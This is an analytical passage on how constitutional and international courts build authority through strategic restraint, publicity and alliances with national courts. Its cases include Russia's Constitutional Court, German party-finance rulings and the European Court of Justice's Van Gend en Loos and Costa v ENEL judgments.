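Later that year the Court spent 52 sessions on Yeltsin's ban on the Communist Party. It heard 62 witnesses and fined Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, for refusing to testify. In November it upheld the ban on the party's national bodies but protected its local branches and its property. Both sides could claim victory, and many Russian observers admired the compromise. But the case divided the judges, and some urged the Court to turn from high politics to civil rights.

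Zorkin did the opposite. He commented publicly on pending cases, and in the spring of 1993 he clashed repeatedly with Yeltsin over presidential power. On 21 September Yeltsin dissolved parliament by decree and instructed the Court not to meet. Zorkin called an emergency session that day, and after three hours he announced that the decree was grounds for removing the president. Four judges had voted against him. Yeltsin won the violent struggle with parliament that followed. Zorkin resigned as chair after Yeltsin's chief of staff threatened him with criminal charges, and on 7 October Yeltsin suspended the Court.

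The new constitution kept the Court, although some had expected Yeltsin to leave it out. A law of July 1994, which the judges helped to draft, ended the Court's power to start its own cases, rule on political parties or advise on impeachment, and set a twelve-year term for new judges. The Court began hearing cases again in March 1995.

Epstein and colleagues sorted the Court's decisions by subject, covering the period before the suspension and the first two years after the Court resumed work. They also used speeches, interviews, press reports and scholarship to estimate whether the elected actors' tolerance intervals overlapped on each subject.

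| Subject | Decisions, 1992–93 | Overlap? | Decisions, 1995–96 | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President against parliament | 9 (31%) | No | 4 (12%) | No |
| Centre against regions | 9 (31%) | No | 6 (18%) | Yes |
| Individual rights | 11 (38%) | Yes | 24 (71%) | Yes |
| Total | 29 | | 34 | |

The share of decisions on safe subjects, those with an overlap, rose from 38% to 88%. At least some of the judges intended this. In December 1995, shortly before a parliamentary election, a group of deputies challenged the rule that a party needed 5% of the vote to win seats from its list. The Court refused to hear the case, and the judge Boris Ebzeev later said that it "should not be itching for a political fight". It mostly sided with Yeltsin over the war in Chechnya. In 1998 it ruled that he could not run for a third term, but he had already said he would not. Yeltsin disliked another ruling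 that year but obeyed it, saying that once the Court had ruled "there's nothing more one can do".

The figures fit the model, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Part of the jump to 88% comes from disputes between the centre and the regions, which Epstein and colleagues count as unsafe in the first period and safe in the second. If we count only individual rights, the rise is from 38% to 71%. The overlap on regional disputes appeared because the new constitution had settled the fight between Yeltsin and parliament, during which both sides had courted regional leaders. The Court's restraint can't have caused the overlap, because the Court was suspended when the constitution came into force.

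The 1994 law also changed the Court's work directly, by removing some political cases and making it easier for citizens to complain. Epstein and colleagues answer that the judges still had plenty of choice, because they considered about 1,500 petitions after the Court reopened and decided only a small fraction of them. Epstein and colleagues concede that a full test would need data on all the petitions.

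Public confidence is a bigger problem for the theory. In January 1993 only 10% of Russians said they generally trusted the Court, against 23% for the president, and surveys later in the decade found little change. Yeltsin's behaviour improved without the growth in diffuse support that, according to the theory, should have caused it.

The Court's later history also counts against the long-run prediction. Trochev (2008) argues in *Judging Russia* that courts do not gain power steadily, and that those relying on their reputation flourish only if a capable state supports them. Russia's state became more capable under Vladimir Putin, but he used the federal courts to strike down regional laws and so weaken the regional governments that might have limited him. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court, again chaired by Zorkin, took only days to approve amendments that let Putin run for two more terms.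 After 25 years of caution towards presidents, the Court had survived but did not use its position to check one. *Russia's Lost Guardian*, a Riddle essay, recommends the Court of 1991–1998 to future reformers as a reform that worked, though that period includes its fights with Yeltsin as well as its retreat.

### From cheap rulings to costly ones

Clifford Carrubba's 2009 model of how courts develop gives another reason to expect early caution to strengthen a court later. A new court has little public support, so a government will obey it only when it loses little by complying. If the court starts with such cases, the public sees the government complying and begins to support the court. Defying the court then becomes more harmful to the government, and the court can start to rule in cases where the government has more to lose by complying. In terms of the earlier inequality, the court keeps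 b small until a has grown.

Carrubba and Gabel (2013), in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*, call the link between compliance and legitimacy a "virtuous circle", but ask where the first acts of compliance come from. They argue that governments create an international court to help them keep an agreement that benefits them all, and that the court does this by exposing violations. It can hold its members to what they wanted from the agreement when they made it, but it can't push them further. If they are right, early restraint can't raise a court's power above the limit its founders set.

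They also show that a high compliance rate can make a cautious court look much more effective than it is. In their example, a government breaks its obligations ninety times and gets away with almost all of them. It still obeys five of the six rulings against it, because litigants and judges avoid most of the cases in which it would refuse to comply.

Shai Dothan's theory of how courts build their reputations explains why easy victories may add little to a court's reputation. In *How International Courts Enhance Their Legitimacy*, Dothan (2013) distinguishes a court's reputation, the expectation that states will comply with its judgments, from its legitimacy, the public's belief that those judgments are just, legally correct and unbiased. A state that defies a court with a high reputation harms itself more, because it breaks a stronger expectation. Observers can infer that a state feared the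 consequences of refusing when it complies with a demanding judgment, but they learn little when it complies with an easy one, since it may simply have agreed.

A court that never asks states for anything difficult gains hardly any reputation, however often they obey it. It would do better to ask for slightly more each time and stop just short of what would provoke defiance. Judgments that demand a lot of states may also damage the court's legitimacy, particularly if the public dislikes them, so building a reputation can conflict with maintaining legitimacy.

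Dothan applied the theory to the European Court of Human Rights. According to ECHR Blog's *Article on Judicial Tactics in the European Court* (2011), critics had accused the court of treating developing states more harshly than Western European ones, and some observers thought its judgments were growing more demanding. Dothan attributes both patterns to the court's efforts to build its reputation. In this account, criticism from a state that usually complies, such as the United Kingdom, damages the court more than criticism from Russia or Poland, so the court treats Britain more gently. The obvious alternative explanation is that some states committed worse violations and deserved harsher judgments. Dothan acknowledges that visible favouritism would harm the court's legitimacy, so it may sometimes have to rule against a powerful state.

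The International Court of Justice has used a method close to Marshall's. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), it found that American attacks on Iranian oil installations were not necessary and did not qualify as lawful self-defence. But it awarded Iran nothing, because the two countries had no relevant trade at the time for the attacks to disrupt. The court thus rejected the American legal justification without issuing an order that the United States could disobey.

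### When a concession pays for itself

Economists would treat this kind of restraint as an investment. A court gives up c now by letting the government win, and in return it gains g in every later year. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a gain next year is worth to the court today. It is lower if the court is impatient or might not survive the year. Next year's gain is worth δg today, the following year's is worth δ²g, and so on. Over an unlimited future these add up to δg/(1 − δ), so the concession is worth making if

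c < δg/(1 − δ)

Suppose the court loses 10 by giving way and gains 2 a year afterwards, and δ is 0.9. The later gains are worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, which is more than the loss, so the court should give way. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value today of later gains | Worth giving up 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 2 a year for ever, δ = 0.9 | 18.0 | Yes |
| Same, but δ = 0.8 | 8.0 | No |
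| δ = 0.9, gains last 8 years | 10.3 | Barely |
| δ = 0.9, gains last 5 years | 7.4 | No |
| δ = 0.9, gains for ever but starting in year 7 | 9.6 | No |

A short horizon reverses the answer even if the court's patience and the yearly gain stay the same. Judges' interests can therefore conflict with their court's. A court may last for centuries, but a judge with five years left on the bench will see only 7.4 of the 18. AI safety institutes may face the same difficulty if the technology they examine changes faster than they can build authority.

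The formula also assumes that the court gives way only once. If it gives up 10 every year, including this one, the total loss is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and gains of 2 a year will never make up for it. The formula takes g as given, but if restraint brings the court no later power, g is zero and even a perfectly patient court should not give way.

### Courts that gained little from restraint

Japan's Supreme Court is the standard example of a court with great formal power that is reluctant to use it. The 1947 constitution lets it strike down any law. In the 1959 *Sunagawa* case, it reversed a lower court's ruling that American military bases violated the constitution's renunciation of war. It reasoned that the security treaty with the United States was too political for judges to review unless it was clearly unconstitutional. The Court did not strike down a statute until 1973, when it rejected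 the especially harsh penalty for killing a parent. In 1976 and 1985, it found that unequal electoral districts violated the constitution but let the election results stand.

By July 2024 the Court had held laws unconstitutional only thirteen times, but its recent rulings have been bolder. In 2023 it struck down a requirement that people be sterilised before changing their legal gender, and in 2024 it ordered the state to compensate victims of forced sterilisation under a repealed eugenics law. Decades of caution may have given the Court the authority to make these rulings. But the rulings left the cabinet's main policies alone, and a gain that takes fifty years to arrive is worth very little at the start. With δ at 0.9, a gain of 2 in fifty years is worth about 0.01 today.

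Japan's politics may explain the Court's record better than any strategy does. The Liberal Democratic Party has governed with only two short interruptions since 1955, so it has chosen nearly all the justices. They usually join the Court in their sixties and must retire at 70, which leaves them little time to use any authority they might gain through earlier restraint.

Chile's ordinary courts deferred under far worse conditions. After the coup of September 1973, General Augusto Pinochet's junta closed Congress but left the Supreme Court in place, and the Court's president welcomed the new regime. Church-backed human rights lawyers filed habeas corpus petitions, asking judges to examine whether detentions were lawful. The political scientist Lisa Hilbink found that the courts rejected all but ten of about 5,400 such petitions in the regime's first ten years. The judges kept their posts and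 their formal independence. When democracy returned, an official truth commission condemned them for failing to protect the regime's victims.

Hilbink attributes this mainly to a professional culture in which judges saw obedience to the rulers as political neutrality, and to the Supreme Court's control over promotions. If so, the judges were not trying to build power for later, and Chile is a poor test of strategic restraint. It does show that a court can hold back for years and end up with less public respect.

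A different Chilean court took risks and did better. In 1985 the Constitutional Court, which Pinochet's own 1980 constitution had created, held that a plebiscite on extending his rule needed an independent electoral tribunal. The regime complied, and Pinochet lost the vote in 1988. Verdugo (2021), in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It*, argues that the judges had trapped the regime in a "constitutional paradox". Pinochet badly wanted to win, so b was high, but defying the court would have divided the regime's supporters and discredited the constitution on which it based its claim to rule. Verdugo adds that the court served the regime's interests in other cases, so it did not consistently defend democracy.

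Helfer and Alter made a more direct comparison, of three regional international courts with similar jurisdiction and rules about who could bring cases. The European Union's court made the boldest law, and its doctrines became an accepted part of its authority. The Andean and West African courts were more cautious, but Helfer and Alter found little sign that caution had made either more legitimate. The Andean court did avoid serious attacks from governments. As with Marshall's Court, there is better evidence that restraint protects a court than that it makes one powerful. Three courts can't settle the matter, though, because the cautious ones might have fared even worse if they had been bold.

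### Temporary and permanent deference

Deference is more likely to be temporary if the court can still rule differently in later cases. In the Communist Party case, Russia's judges gave each side part of what it wanted and kept their power over such disputes until the 1994 law removed it. Japan's Supreme Court gave up much more in *Sunagawa*, because its reasoning put the American alliance almost beyond judicial review in future cases.

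Restraint is also more useful to a court when the change it is waiting for will probably happen. Epstein and Knight (2018), in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*, cite research showing that Argentina's Supreme Court tended to side with the government when a single party or coalition controlled it, and often defied it when power was divided. An Argentine judge who held back under a united government had good reason to expect a better moment later, much more than a Japanese judge had in the 1960s.

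Meanwhile, the government may be choosing the next judges. If it appoints only cautious ones, or if senior judges promote only people like themselves, nobody may be left who wants to use the authority the court has built up. A useful sign that the court is gaining authority is that the government begins to obey rulings that do more harm to its interests. Dothan's argument implies that a court has gained almost nothing if, after twenty years, the government obeys all its rulings but the cases are still the same small ones.

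Recent research is more sceptical of restraint as a general policy. Epstein and Knight still advise judges to anticipate how politicians will react, but they accept that governments regularly attack courts, which should not happen if judges could predict those reactions perfectly. Judges misread what politicians want, and some would rather take a mild reprisal than make a decision they think is wrong. One method they describe is writing vague opinions when defiance is likely. The US Supreme Court did this in 1955, when it left unclear exactly what Southern officials had to do to desegregate their schools. A vague opinion spares the court an obvious defeat but makes evasion harder to identify.

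Verdugo argues that judges under authoritarian governments should decide case by case whether to confront the regime, rather than avoid conflict by default. They should compare what the regime would lose from the ruling with what it would lose by disobeying, and confront it when it would lose more by disobeying. This advice is useful against a regime that needs its own constitution and has supporters who might desert it, but less useful against one that already controls the court. Bolivia's Constitutional Court, for example, removed the limit on presidential terms so that President Evo Morales could keep running for office.

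## Publicity: when the public can see that a ruling was ignored

A cautious court avoids giving orders that the government would ignore. If voters are watching, the court may be able to give orders that the government would otherwise ignore, because open defiance would lose it votes. A government that dislikes a ruling therefore does best to evade it unnoticed. It often can, since carrying out a ruling usually means writing a new law that few people will read.

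Georg Vanberg gives an example from German party finance in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005). In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a fixed payment to every party that won at least 2% of the vote in a federal election. Parliament's replacement law paid parties one mark per vote, plus 0.30 marks for each of the first five million votes. A party with five million votes received a bonus of 1.5 million marks, which in practice was little different from the payment the court had rejected. Fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for the law, and the federal president signed it only after a delay.

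A government can also do nothing. In 1980 the court ruled that the tax treatment of civil servants' pensions violated the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. According to Krehbiel's *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy* (2016), the government set up a committee and cited the difficulty of the subject. Twelve years after the ruling, there was still no new law. When civil servants complained again, the court found the delay was not unreasonable.

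### The evasion game

Vanberg's theory is that a court can constrain a government if two conditions hold. Enough voters must be loyal to the court to punish a government that ignores its rulings, and they must be able to see when the government does this. Krehbiel's one-round game, which builds on Vanberg's work, shows how the two conditions interact.

The game begins when somebody challenges a law that the government wants to keep and the court wants to strike down. The court decides whether to hold a public hearing, and then whether to uphold the law. If it upholds the law, the game ends. If it strikes the law down, the government either complies or evades. Each side knows what the other wants, but neither knows whether voters will notice an evasion. Both put the probability of voters noticing at π without a hearing and φ after one, and Krehbiel assumes that φ is higher than π.

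The law is worth α to the government, and getting caught would lose it β in votes. If nobody notices the evasion, the government keeps the law. If voters notice, it loses both the law and the votes. Evasion is therefore worth α(1 − π) − βπ, while compliance is worth 0, so the government complies if

π > α/(α + β)

If few voters are loyal to the court, β is small and the right-hand side is close to 1, so the government evades almost everything. If the subject is obscure, π is small and the government evades even a well-loved court. (This is the earlier compliance rule with r at zero and a equal to α + β.)

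The court gains A if its ruling takes effect and loses I if the government gets away with evasion, which would encourage others to try it. It strikes down the law if

π > I/(A + I)

A hearing replaces π with φ in both conditions, but takes up the judges' time and the court's money, at a cost of κ.

Suppose the law is worth 10 to the government, which would lose 15 if the public caught it evading a ruling. The government complies if the chance of being caught is above 10/25, or 0.4. The court has 10 to gain and 10 to lose by striking down the law, so it does so if that chance is above 0.5. Without a hearing, the chance is only 0.3. Evasion would be worth 10 × 0.7 − 15 × 0.3 = 2.5 to the government, so the court upholds the law rather than see its ruling evaded. If the court holds a hearing, it loses 1 but raises the chance to 0.6. Evasion is then worth 10 × 0.4 − 15 × 0.6 = −5, so the government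 complies and the court gets 10 − 1 = 9.

| Situation | Chance that voters notice | Penalty if they do | Government complies above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure law, no hearing | 0.3 | 15 | 0.40 | Court upholds the law |
| Same law, with a hearing | 0.6 | 15 | 0.40 | Court strikes it down, government complies |
| With a hearing, but few voters are loyal to the court | 0.6 | 5 | 0.67 | Court strikes it down, government evades |
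| Law so technical that a hearing would barely help | 0.35 | 15 | 0.40 | Court holds no hearing and upholds the law |

Oddly, the court counts a ruling as effective only if voters are watching, even when the government has already decided to comply. With these numbers and a 0.45 chance that voters are watching, the government would obey a ruling against the law, but the court still upholds it. If the court anticipated that the government would obey, it would strike down the law.

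### Evidence from Germany

Vanberg tested his theory on the German court's rulings on statutes between 1983 and 1995. He used hearings as a measure of public attention and classed cases as simple or complex by subject, so tax cases always counted as complex and family law cases as simple. In line with his theory, the court was more likely to strike down a law if it had held a hearing, if the subject was simple and if interest groups had criticised the law in the proceedings.

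Hüller's (2014) *Sind Bundesverfassungsrichter ‚rationale Trottel'?* ("Are Federal Constitutional Court Judges 'Rational Fools'?") explains the same results without assuming that judges act strategically. Judges may defer to parliament on complex subjects because the constitution gives no clear answer there. A law that attracts a lot of constitutional criticism may be unconstitutional. A plaintiff with a strong case has more reason to insist on a hearing, so hearings may coincide with victories even if publicity has no effect. Hüller also doubts that evasion is a threat in most cases. The court has a statutory power to specify who must carry out its rulings and how, and parliament often needs a valid law itself. If parliament held an election under an unconstitutional electoral law, for example, somebody could challenge the result.

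Krehbiel's data address some of these objections. He extended Vanberg's dataset to 613 cases from 1983 to 2013, leaving out those in which the court had no choice about holding a hearing. The court held a hearing in 18% of them. He treated a government brief defending the law as a sign that the government might evade a ruling, since a government is more likely to fight for a law it has defended. The table gives his main estimates, which control for factors such as the number of briefs and whether the law was federal.

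| Outcome | Cases compared | Estimated chances |
|---|---|---|
| Court holds a hearing | Government filed a brief / did not | 17% / 6% |
| Court holds a hearing, brief filed | Simple subject / complex subject | 25% / 12% |
| Court holds a hearing, brief filed | Complaint by an individual / other case | 24% / 11% |
| Court strikes down the law, brief filed | Hearing / no hearing | 58% / 35% |

The court thus seems to hold hearings where the government cares about the law and voters can follow the dispute. But the theory also predicts no link between hearings and government defeats when there is no threat of evasion, and the evidence for this is weak. Krehbiel found no statistically significant link in the 127 cases without a government brief, but those cases probably included too few hearings to tell whether one existed. The raw association was stronger in them than in cases with a brief,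 with an odds ratio of 3.9 compared with 2.3. Vanberg had also found a difference between simple and complex subjects in how often the court struck down laws, but Krehbiel's estimates show almost none once he accounted for hearings and other factors.

Krehbiel also checked whether hearings bring publicity. He counted press articles on 231 cases from 2000 to 2013 and found that rulings after a hearing received about 90% more coverage than rulings without one. The press might have covered these cases heavily anyway, so he compared coverage of the two groups before the court announced a hearing and found no significant difference. That comparison offers only limited reassurance, because the average case had received just 0.27 articles by then. His estimate of the early difference was larger than that of the later one, but far less precise.

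Courts can also choose when to rule. *Elections, Public Awareness, and the Efficacy of Constitutional Review* (Krehbiel 2019) argues that voters pay more attention to politics near a national election, so that is a good time for courts to rule against the government. Krehbiel had earlier found that the German court was more likely to strike down laws shortly before an election, but only if the government might evade the ruling and the election came at the end of a normal term. The second condition makes sense because judges can't time their rulings around an election they don't expect.

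### Press releases in Mexico

Mexico's Supreme Court can publicise a ruling by issuing a press release to the national media. Staton's *When Judges Go Public* uses data he collected on the Court's constitutional cases to try to explain its rulings and press releases together. Judges considering striking down a law may already be planning how to publicise the decision, so a study that took the rulings as given could misread why the Court publicised only some of them. Staton reasoned that judges would care most about what the public hears when they overrule elected officials. Krehbiel credits this work with showing that public attention to a court depends partly on what the court does, whereas Vanberg had stressed that courts can't rely on that attention.

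*Decisions, Case Promotion, and Compliance* (Staton 2010) describes a ruling from the summer of 2000 that the Court chose to promote. During the 1994 peso crisis, the government had taken on the debts of several failing banks, one of the most controversial policies of the period. The Chamber of Deputies wanted records of the rescue that President Ernesto Zedillo refused to release, and the Court ruled for the deputies. Zedillo's party had just lost the presidency and one chamber of the legislature was on the Court's side, so a press release probably added little to the pressure on him.

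Publicity can also harm a court. Staton and Moore summarise Staton's view that judges should seek attention when political conditions favour their independence and may prefer obscurity when they don't. In Grundmanns' model in *Mobilizing the Public*, a court that attracts attention looks weak if the government openly ignores it, and loses standing if the audience prefers the government's policy. But in the same model, the government always evades the court's ruling if no newspaper, opposition party or interest group rouses the public.

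In Krehbiel's game, by contrast, the court suffers when voters don't notice an evasion. Both assumptions are plausible, because other officials learn from a quiet evasion that they can probably ignore the court too, and everybody learns it from open defiance.

### Vague rulings

*The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) gives two reasons why judges write vague rulings, even though officials are less likely to carry them out than clear ones. One is that judges may not know which policy would best achieve their aim, so they leave the details to officials who know more. The other is that vagueness hides defiance, because nobody can say exactly when a government has disobeyed an order to act "within a reasonable time". But voters then can't put pressure on a government that would have given way to a clear order.

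Suppose a clear order is worth 10 to the court if the government obeys. If the government defies it, voters notice 80% of the time and the court loses 10 in reputation, an expected loss of 8. A vague order always produces a token change worth 3, but 20% of the time voters notice that the change is only token, and the court again loses 10. The vague order is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1. If q is the chance that the government would defy a clear order, the clear order is worth 10(1 − q) − 8q. This is more than 1 only if q is below one half, so the court should issue a clear order if it thinks the government will probably obey, and a vague one otherwise.

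Such behaviour would also distort the evidence behind the puzzle. If judges write vaguely mainly when they expect resistance, officials will carry out vague rulings less often than clear ones, even if the vagueness itself has no effect.

### Where public support comes from

All of this depends on voters who will defend the court, and Germany's court has had plenty of them. In surveys that Krehbiel reports, 82% of respondents trusted it in 1982, 73% in 1993 and 80% in 2011. In 1993, 44% trusted the federal parliament and 23% the political parties. Limbach (2000), then the court's president, noted that it had long ranked first among twelve public institutions in a survey question about trust. A member of parliament told Vanberg that a serious confrontation with the court could easily leave a politician with "a bloody nose".

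James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Vanessa Baird compared public attitudes to high courts in the United States and many European countries in a 1998 study. Older courts tended to have more diffuse support. The three argued that a court builds this loyalty gradually, by satisfying one group after another as different issues come before it. Age may matter less than the pattern suggests. Governments sometimes abolish or remake unpopular courts, so the courts that last are disproportionately popular ones. Many old courts are also in older democracies, where people may have more trust in public institutions generally.

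In *Why Do We Comply With the Judicial Branch?*, Gibson offers a more specific explanation, positivity theory, which holds that almost any exposure to a court increases people's loyalty to it, even when they dislike the decision. According to the theory, a news report about an unpopular ruling also shows judges in robes and a building like a temple, and viewers absorb the idea that courts are different from ordinary politics. If so, each time a weak court publicised a ruling, it would also strengthen the loyalty that makes publicity work. But Gibson concedes that scholars have accepted the theory more readily than the evidence on individuals warrants. People who already like courts may also pay more attention to them, which would produce the same correlation between exposure and loyalty.

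Gibson's main example is *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election with a 5–4 ruling. The justices split along ideological lines and more than 500 law professors attacked the ruling, yet opposition ended almost at once, even among Democrats. Gibson attributes much of this to the Court's legitimacy, though he accepts that people may also have been tired or resigned. Courts elsewhere have had much less protection. After an election ruling in Nigeria, attackers burned the constitutional court's building, and Bulgaria's government cut off the electricity to its constitutional court.

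Since *Dobbs*, the American evidence has looked worse for positivity theory. Few rulings have received more attention, yet Gibson's own surveys found a lasting drop in loyalty to the Court afterward. People seem to have reacted far more to the decision than to judicial symbols such as robes. The partisan gap that Davis and Hitt found may also mean that β differs between presidents of the two parties. In the example above, a president whose supporters would impose a penalty of 15 obeys after a hearing, while one whose supporters would impose only 5 evades, even though the same number of people are watching.

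Some people stay loyal to a court even when they disagree with its rulings. Otherwise, *Bush v. Gore* would have been much harder to enforce. The extent of this loyalty is hard to estimate because surveys measure how people feel about a court, but seldom whether they would change their vote to defend it.

### When the audience does not object

Germany's best-known case of defiance was also one of its most public. In August 1995 the Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian rule requiring a crucifix in every public elementary school classroom. Chancellor Helmut Kohl called the ruling "incomprehensible", and Bavaria's premier vowed that the crucifixes would stay. The court tried to calm the dispute by saying in a press release that it had worded part of the decision badly. More than 30,000 people demonstrated against the ruling in Munich, and over 700,000 signed a petition.

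That December Bavaria's parliament passed a law that still required a cross in every classroom, and a judge later joked that the state's schools had more crucifixes than before the ruling. If parents objected for serious reasons, the head teacher had to look for a compromise that respected the majority's wishes as far as possible.

In the game, this happens when voters reward the government for resisting, which makes β negative. The government then evades the ruling no matter how many people are watching. Still, Bavaria passed a law that looked like compliance instead of keeping the old one, so even a government with public support saw some risk in defying the court outright.

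Publicity can also fail to help when the public is indifferent. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a legislative veto, a provision that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive agency's decision without passing a law. Vanberg cites Louis Fisher's count of more than 200 new statutes containing legislative vetoes over the next ten years, most of them giving the power to congressional committees. Anyone could read these provisions in the statute book, but the elected branches found the arrangement useful and few voters had any reason to care.

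## Allies inside the stronger party: the European Court of Justice and national courts

Few people knew the European Court of Justice existed in its early years, so it could not rely on loyal voters. It sat in Luxembourg and ruled on matters such as coal prices and customs duties for the six states that founded the European Economic Community. It had no police, and until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993 it could not fine a government that ignored it. It came to bind governments mainly through their national courts.

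### The preliminary reference procedure

Under Articles 169 and 170 of the Treaty of Rome, which created the Community, the Commission (the Community's executive body) or another member state could take a state to the Court for breaking the treaty. A state that lost had a duty to correct the violation, but if it did nothing, it faced only another lawsuit. The Court ruled against Italy's tax on exports of works of art in December 1968, but Italy did not abolish the tax until 1972, after the Commission had sued again.

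The other route, a preliminary reference under Article 177, starts in a national court. A company or citizen sues there and argues that the treaty supports the claim. The judge suspends the case and asks the European Court what the treaty means. The European Court answers only that question, and the national judge then applies the answer to the facts and decides the case. Any national court may ask, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must.

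The result is an ordinary domestic judgment. If a Dutch tribunal orders a customs refund, the Dutch government can't dismiss the order as the opinion of foreigners. To refuse the refund, it would have to defy a tribunal whose judgments its officials carry out every week and which it relies on when taxpayers refuse to pay. This raises the penalty for defiance, which is *a* in the compliance rule.

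The procedure also raises p, the chance that somebody notices a violation. The Commission had few lawyers, but every importer who paid too much had a reason to check the treaty. The judges recognized this in 1963, writing that "the vigilance of individuals concerned to protect their rights" added an effective form of supervision to the Commission's.

### Van Gend en Loos

In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend & Loos imported a chemical used in glue from West Germany, and customs officials charged a duty of 8%. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), the company said the duty had been 3% when the treaty took effect in January 1958, and Article 12 forbade member states to raise duties on trade with one another. The Dutch authorities replied that they had previously taxed the product as an adhesive, at 10%, so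 the duty had not risen. The Tariefcommissie, the Dutch tribunal for customs appeals, asked the European Court whether a private company could rely on Article 12 and, if so, whether the 8% duty was an unlawful increase.

The governments of the Netherlands, Belgium and West Germany, half the Community's members, argued that Article 12 bound states only towards one another. The Dutch government warned that a different ruling might make states less willing to cooperate. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General advising the judges, also thought that the article imposed a duty only on states.

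The Court disagreed with all of them. It held that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included citizens as well as states. Article 12 was a clear and unconditional prohibition that needed no national legislation to take effect. Individuals could therefore invoke it, and national courts had to protect their rights under it. Lawyers call this doctrine direct effect. The Court added that moving a product into a more heavily taxed category counted as a duty increase, even if no rate had changed.

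The Court did not find that the Netherlands had broken the treaty. It said it had no jurisdiction to settle which duty had applied in 1958, and left that to the Tariefcommissie. Even the Commission, which had argued hardest for direct effect, thought the old duty was 10% and had not been increased. The US Supreme Court had used a similar tactic in *Cohens v. Virginia*, claiming a disputed jurisdiction in a case that gave the objecting government little to resist. But the small sums involved can't have misled the three governments about the importance of the case, since they spent most of their argument on the principle.

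*Revolutionizing European law* (Rasmussen 2014) uses archives to trace the doctrine to the Commission's legal service. Its lawyers had been developing a constitutional reading of European law since 1954, when they worked for the executive of the older coal and steel community. Rasmussen calls the judgment a revolution because the Court's earlier cases had never addressed how to get national courts to apply European law. Some legal scholars think the Court merely drew the logical conclusion from the treaty and those cases. In either account, the Court had support within the Community's institutions before it had much from national judges.

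### Costa v ENEL

The Belgian government had pointed out in *Van Gend* that, whatever the European Court answered, the Dutch tribunal would still have to decide whether it could disregard a later Dutch law that conflicted with the treaty. The Dutch constitution already ranked such treaty provisions above statutes, but the law in several other member states did not. If a parliament could override the treaty by passing a new statute, direct effect would be worth little.

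A dispute over an unpaid electricity bill gave the Court a chance to close the gap. Italy had nationalised its electricity industry in December 1962, in exchange for the Socialist Party's support for the government, and transferred the assets to a state board, ENEL. *How European Law Became Supreme* (Arena, 2018) shows that a Milan lawyer, Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, built the lawsuit as a test case. Stendardi opposed nationalisation and had argued in a 1958 book that the main provisions of the European treaties prevailed over later statutes. Private citizens could not challenge a statute directly, so he needed a dispute whose outcome depended on the nationalisation law. Flaminio Costa, a fellow lawyer who admired him, was both a customer and a shareholder of one of the nationalised companies. At Stendardi's suggestion, Costa stopped ENEL's staff from reading his meter and refused to pay a bill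 for 1,925 lire, about €22 in 2018 money.

Nobody could appeal a claim below 2,000 lire, so Stendardi argued that Milan's small-claims court had to refer the case to the European Court of Justice. The first judge sent it only to the Italian Constitutional Court. Stendardi then challenged the next electricity bill before another judge, Vittorio Emanuele Fabbri, a fellow monarchist sympathiser whom he may have known. In January 1964 Fabbri referred the case to both courts.

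The Italian Constitutional Court ruled on the first bill that February. It held that a later Italian statute prevailed over the earlier one ratifying the treaty, so the nationalisation stood even if it violated the treaty. According to Arena, the Commission's lawyers saw the ruling as a threat to the Community's existence. The European Court's president, Andreas Donner, criticised the "ancient theory" behind the ruling at a conference in March, while Costa's case was pending before his court.

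*Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964) took the opposite view in July. The European Court of Justice reasoned that the states had permanently limited their sovereign rights by creating a Community with real powers of its own. They had accepted the treaty on the basis of reciprocity, and the common rules would vary from country to country if each parliament could override them. The treaty also contained special procedures for states that wanted exemptions, which would be pointless if a state could exempt itself by passing a law. National courts therefore had to apply European law even when a later national statute conflicted with it, a doctrine known as supremacy or primacy.

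The Italian government had called the reference "absolutely inadmissible" because Fabbri had in effect asked whether an Italian law was valid. The European Court of Justice agreed that it could not rule on the law's validity, but said it could extract the questions about the treaty from a badly worded reference and answer those. This let the Court say almost everything needed to decide a case while leaving the decision to a national judge.

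Italy lost very little. Two of the four treaty articles that Costa relied on gave individuals no rights. The third was satisfied if new rules treated foreign businesses no worse than Italian ones, and the nationalisation had shut out both. The fourth prohibited only commercial monopolies that discriminated in trade between member states, and the Court left the Milan judge to decide whether electricity was traded enough for the prohibition to apply. The nationalisation survived, and ENEL kept its dominant position until Italy began opening the market in 1999.

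### Twenty-five years of partial acceptance

Neither judgment gave the Court authority straight away, because national courts still had to adopt their doctrines. The table shows when some leading national courts accepted that judges must set aside a later national statute that conflicts with European law.

| National court | Year | Years after *Costa* |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium's Court of Cassation | 1971 | 7 |
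| Germany's Constitutional Court | 1971 | 7 |
| France's Court of Cassation | 1975 | 11 |
| Italy's Constitutional Court | 1984 | 20 |
| France's Council of State | 1989 | 25 |

Rasmussen concludes that the system stayed fragile because it depended on these courts' cooperation. In his view, the full effects of *Van Gend* came only after the Single European Act of 1986, a treaty to complete the common market, pushed reluctant governments and courts to accept the legal order the Court had built. National courts sent the Court one reference in 1961 and have sent more than 500 a year since 2017.

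### Why national judges and governments went along

Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar, gives legal doctrine a large role in explaining why national judges followed the Court. In his account, the Court justified its rulings in the language that national judges used themselves, which made the rulings hard for a conscientious judge to reject. Judges also became more willing to follow the Court when they saw their counterparts abroad doing so. In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), Weiler argues that governments found binding Community law easier to accept because, from 1966, each could in practice veto new legislation that threatened its important interests.

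Anne-Marie Burley and Walter Mattli, in *Europe before the Court* (1993), put more weight on self-interest. Companies could use European law to attack national rules that hurt them, lawyers gained a new field of practice, and judges gained the power to set aside statutes. They had these incentives whether or not they favoured European unity. The technical language of law also helped keep politicians from interfering, because an objection to a ruling sounded like an attack on the rule of law.

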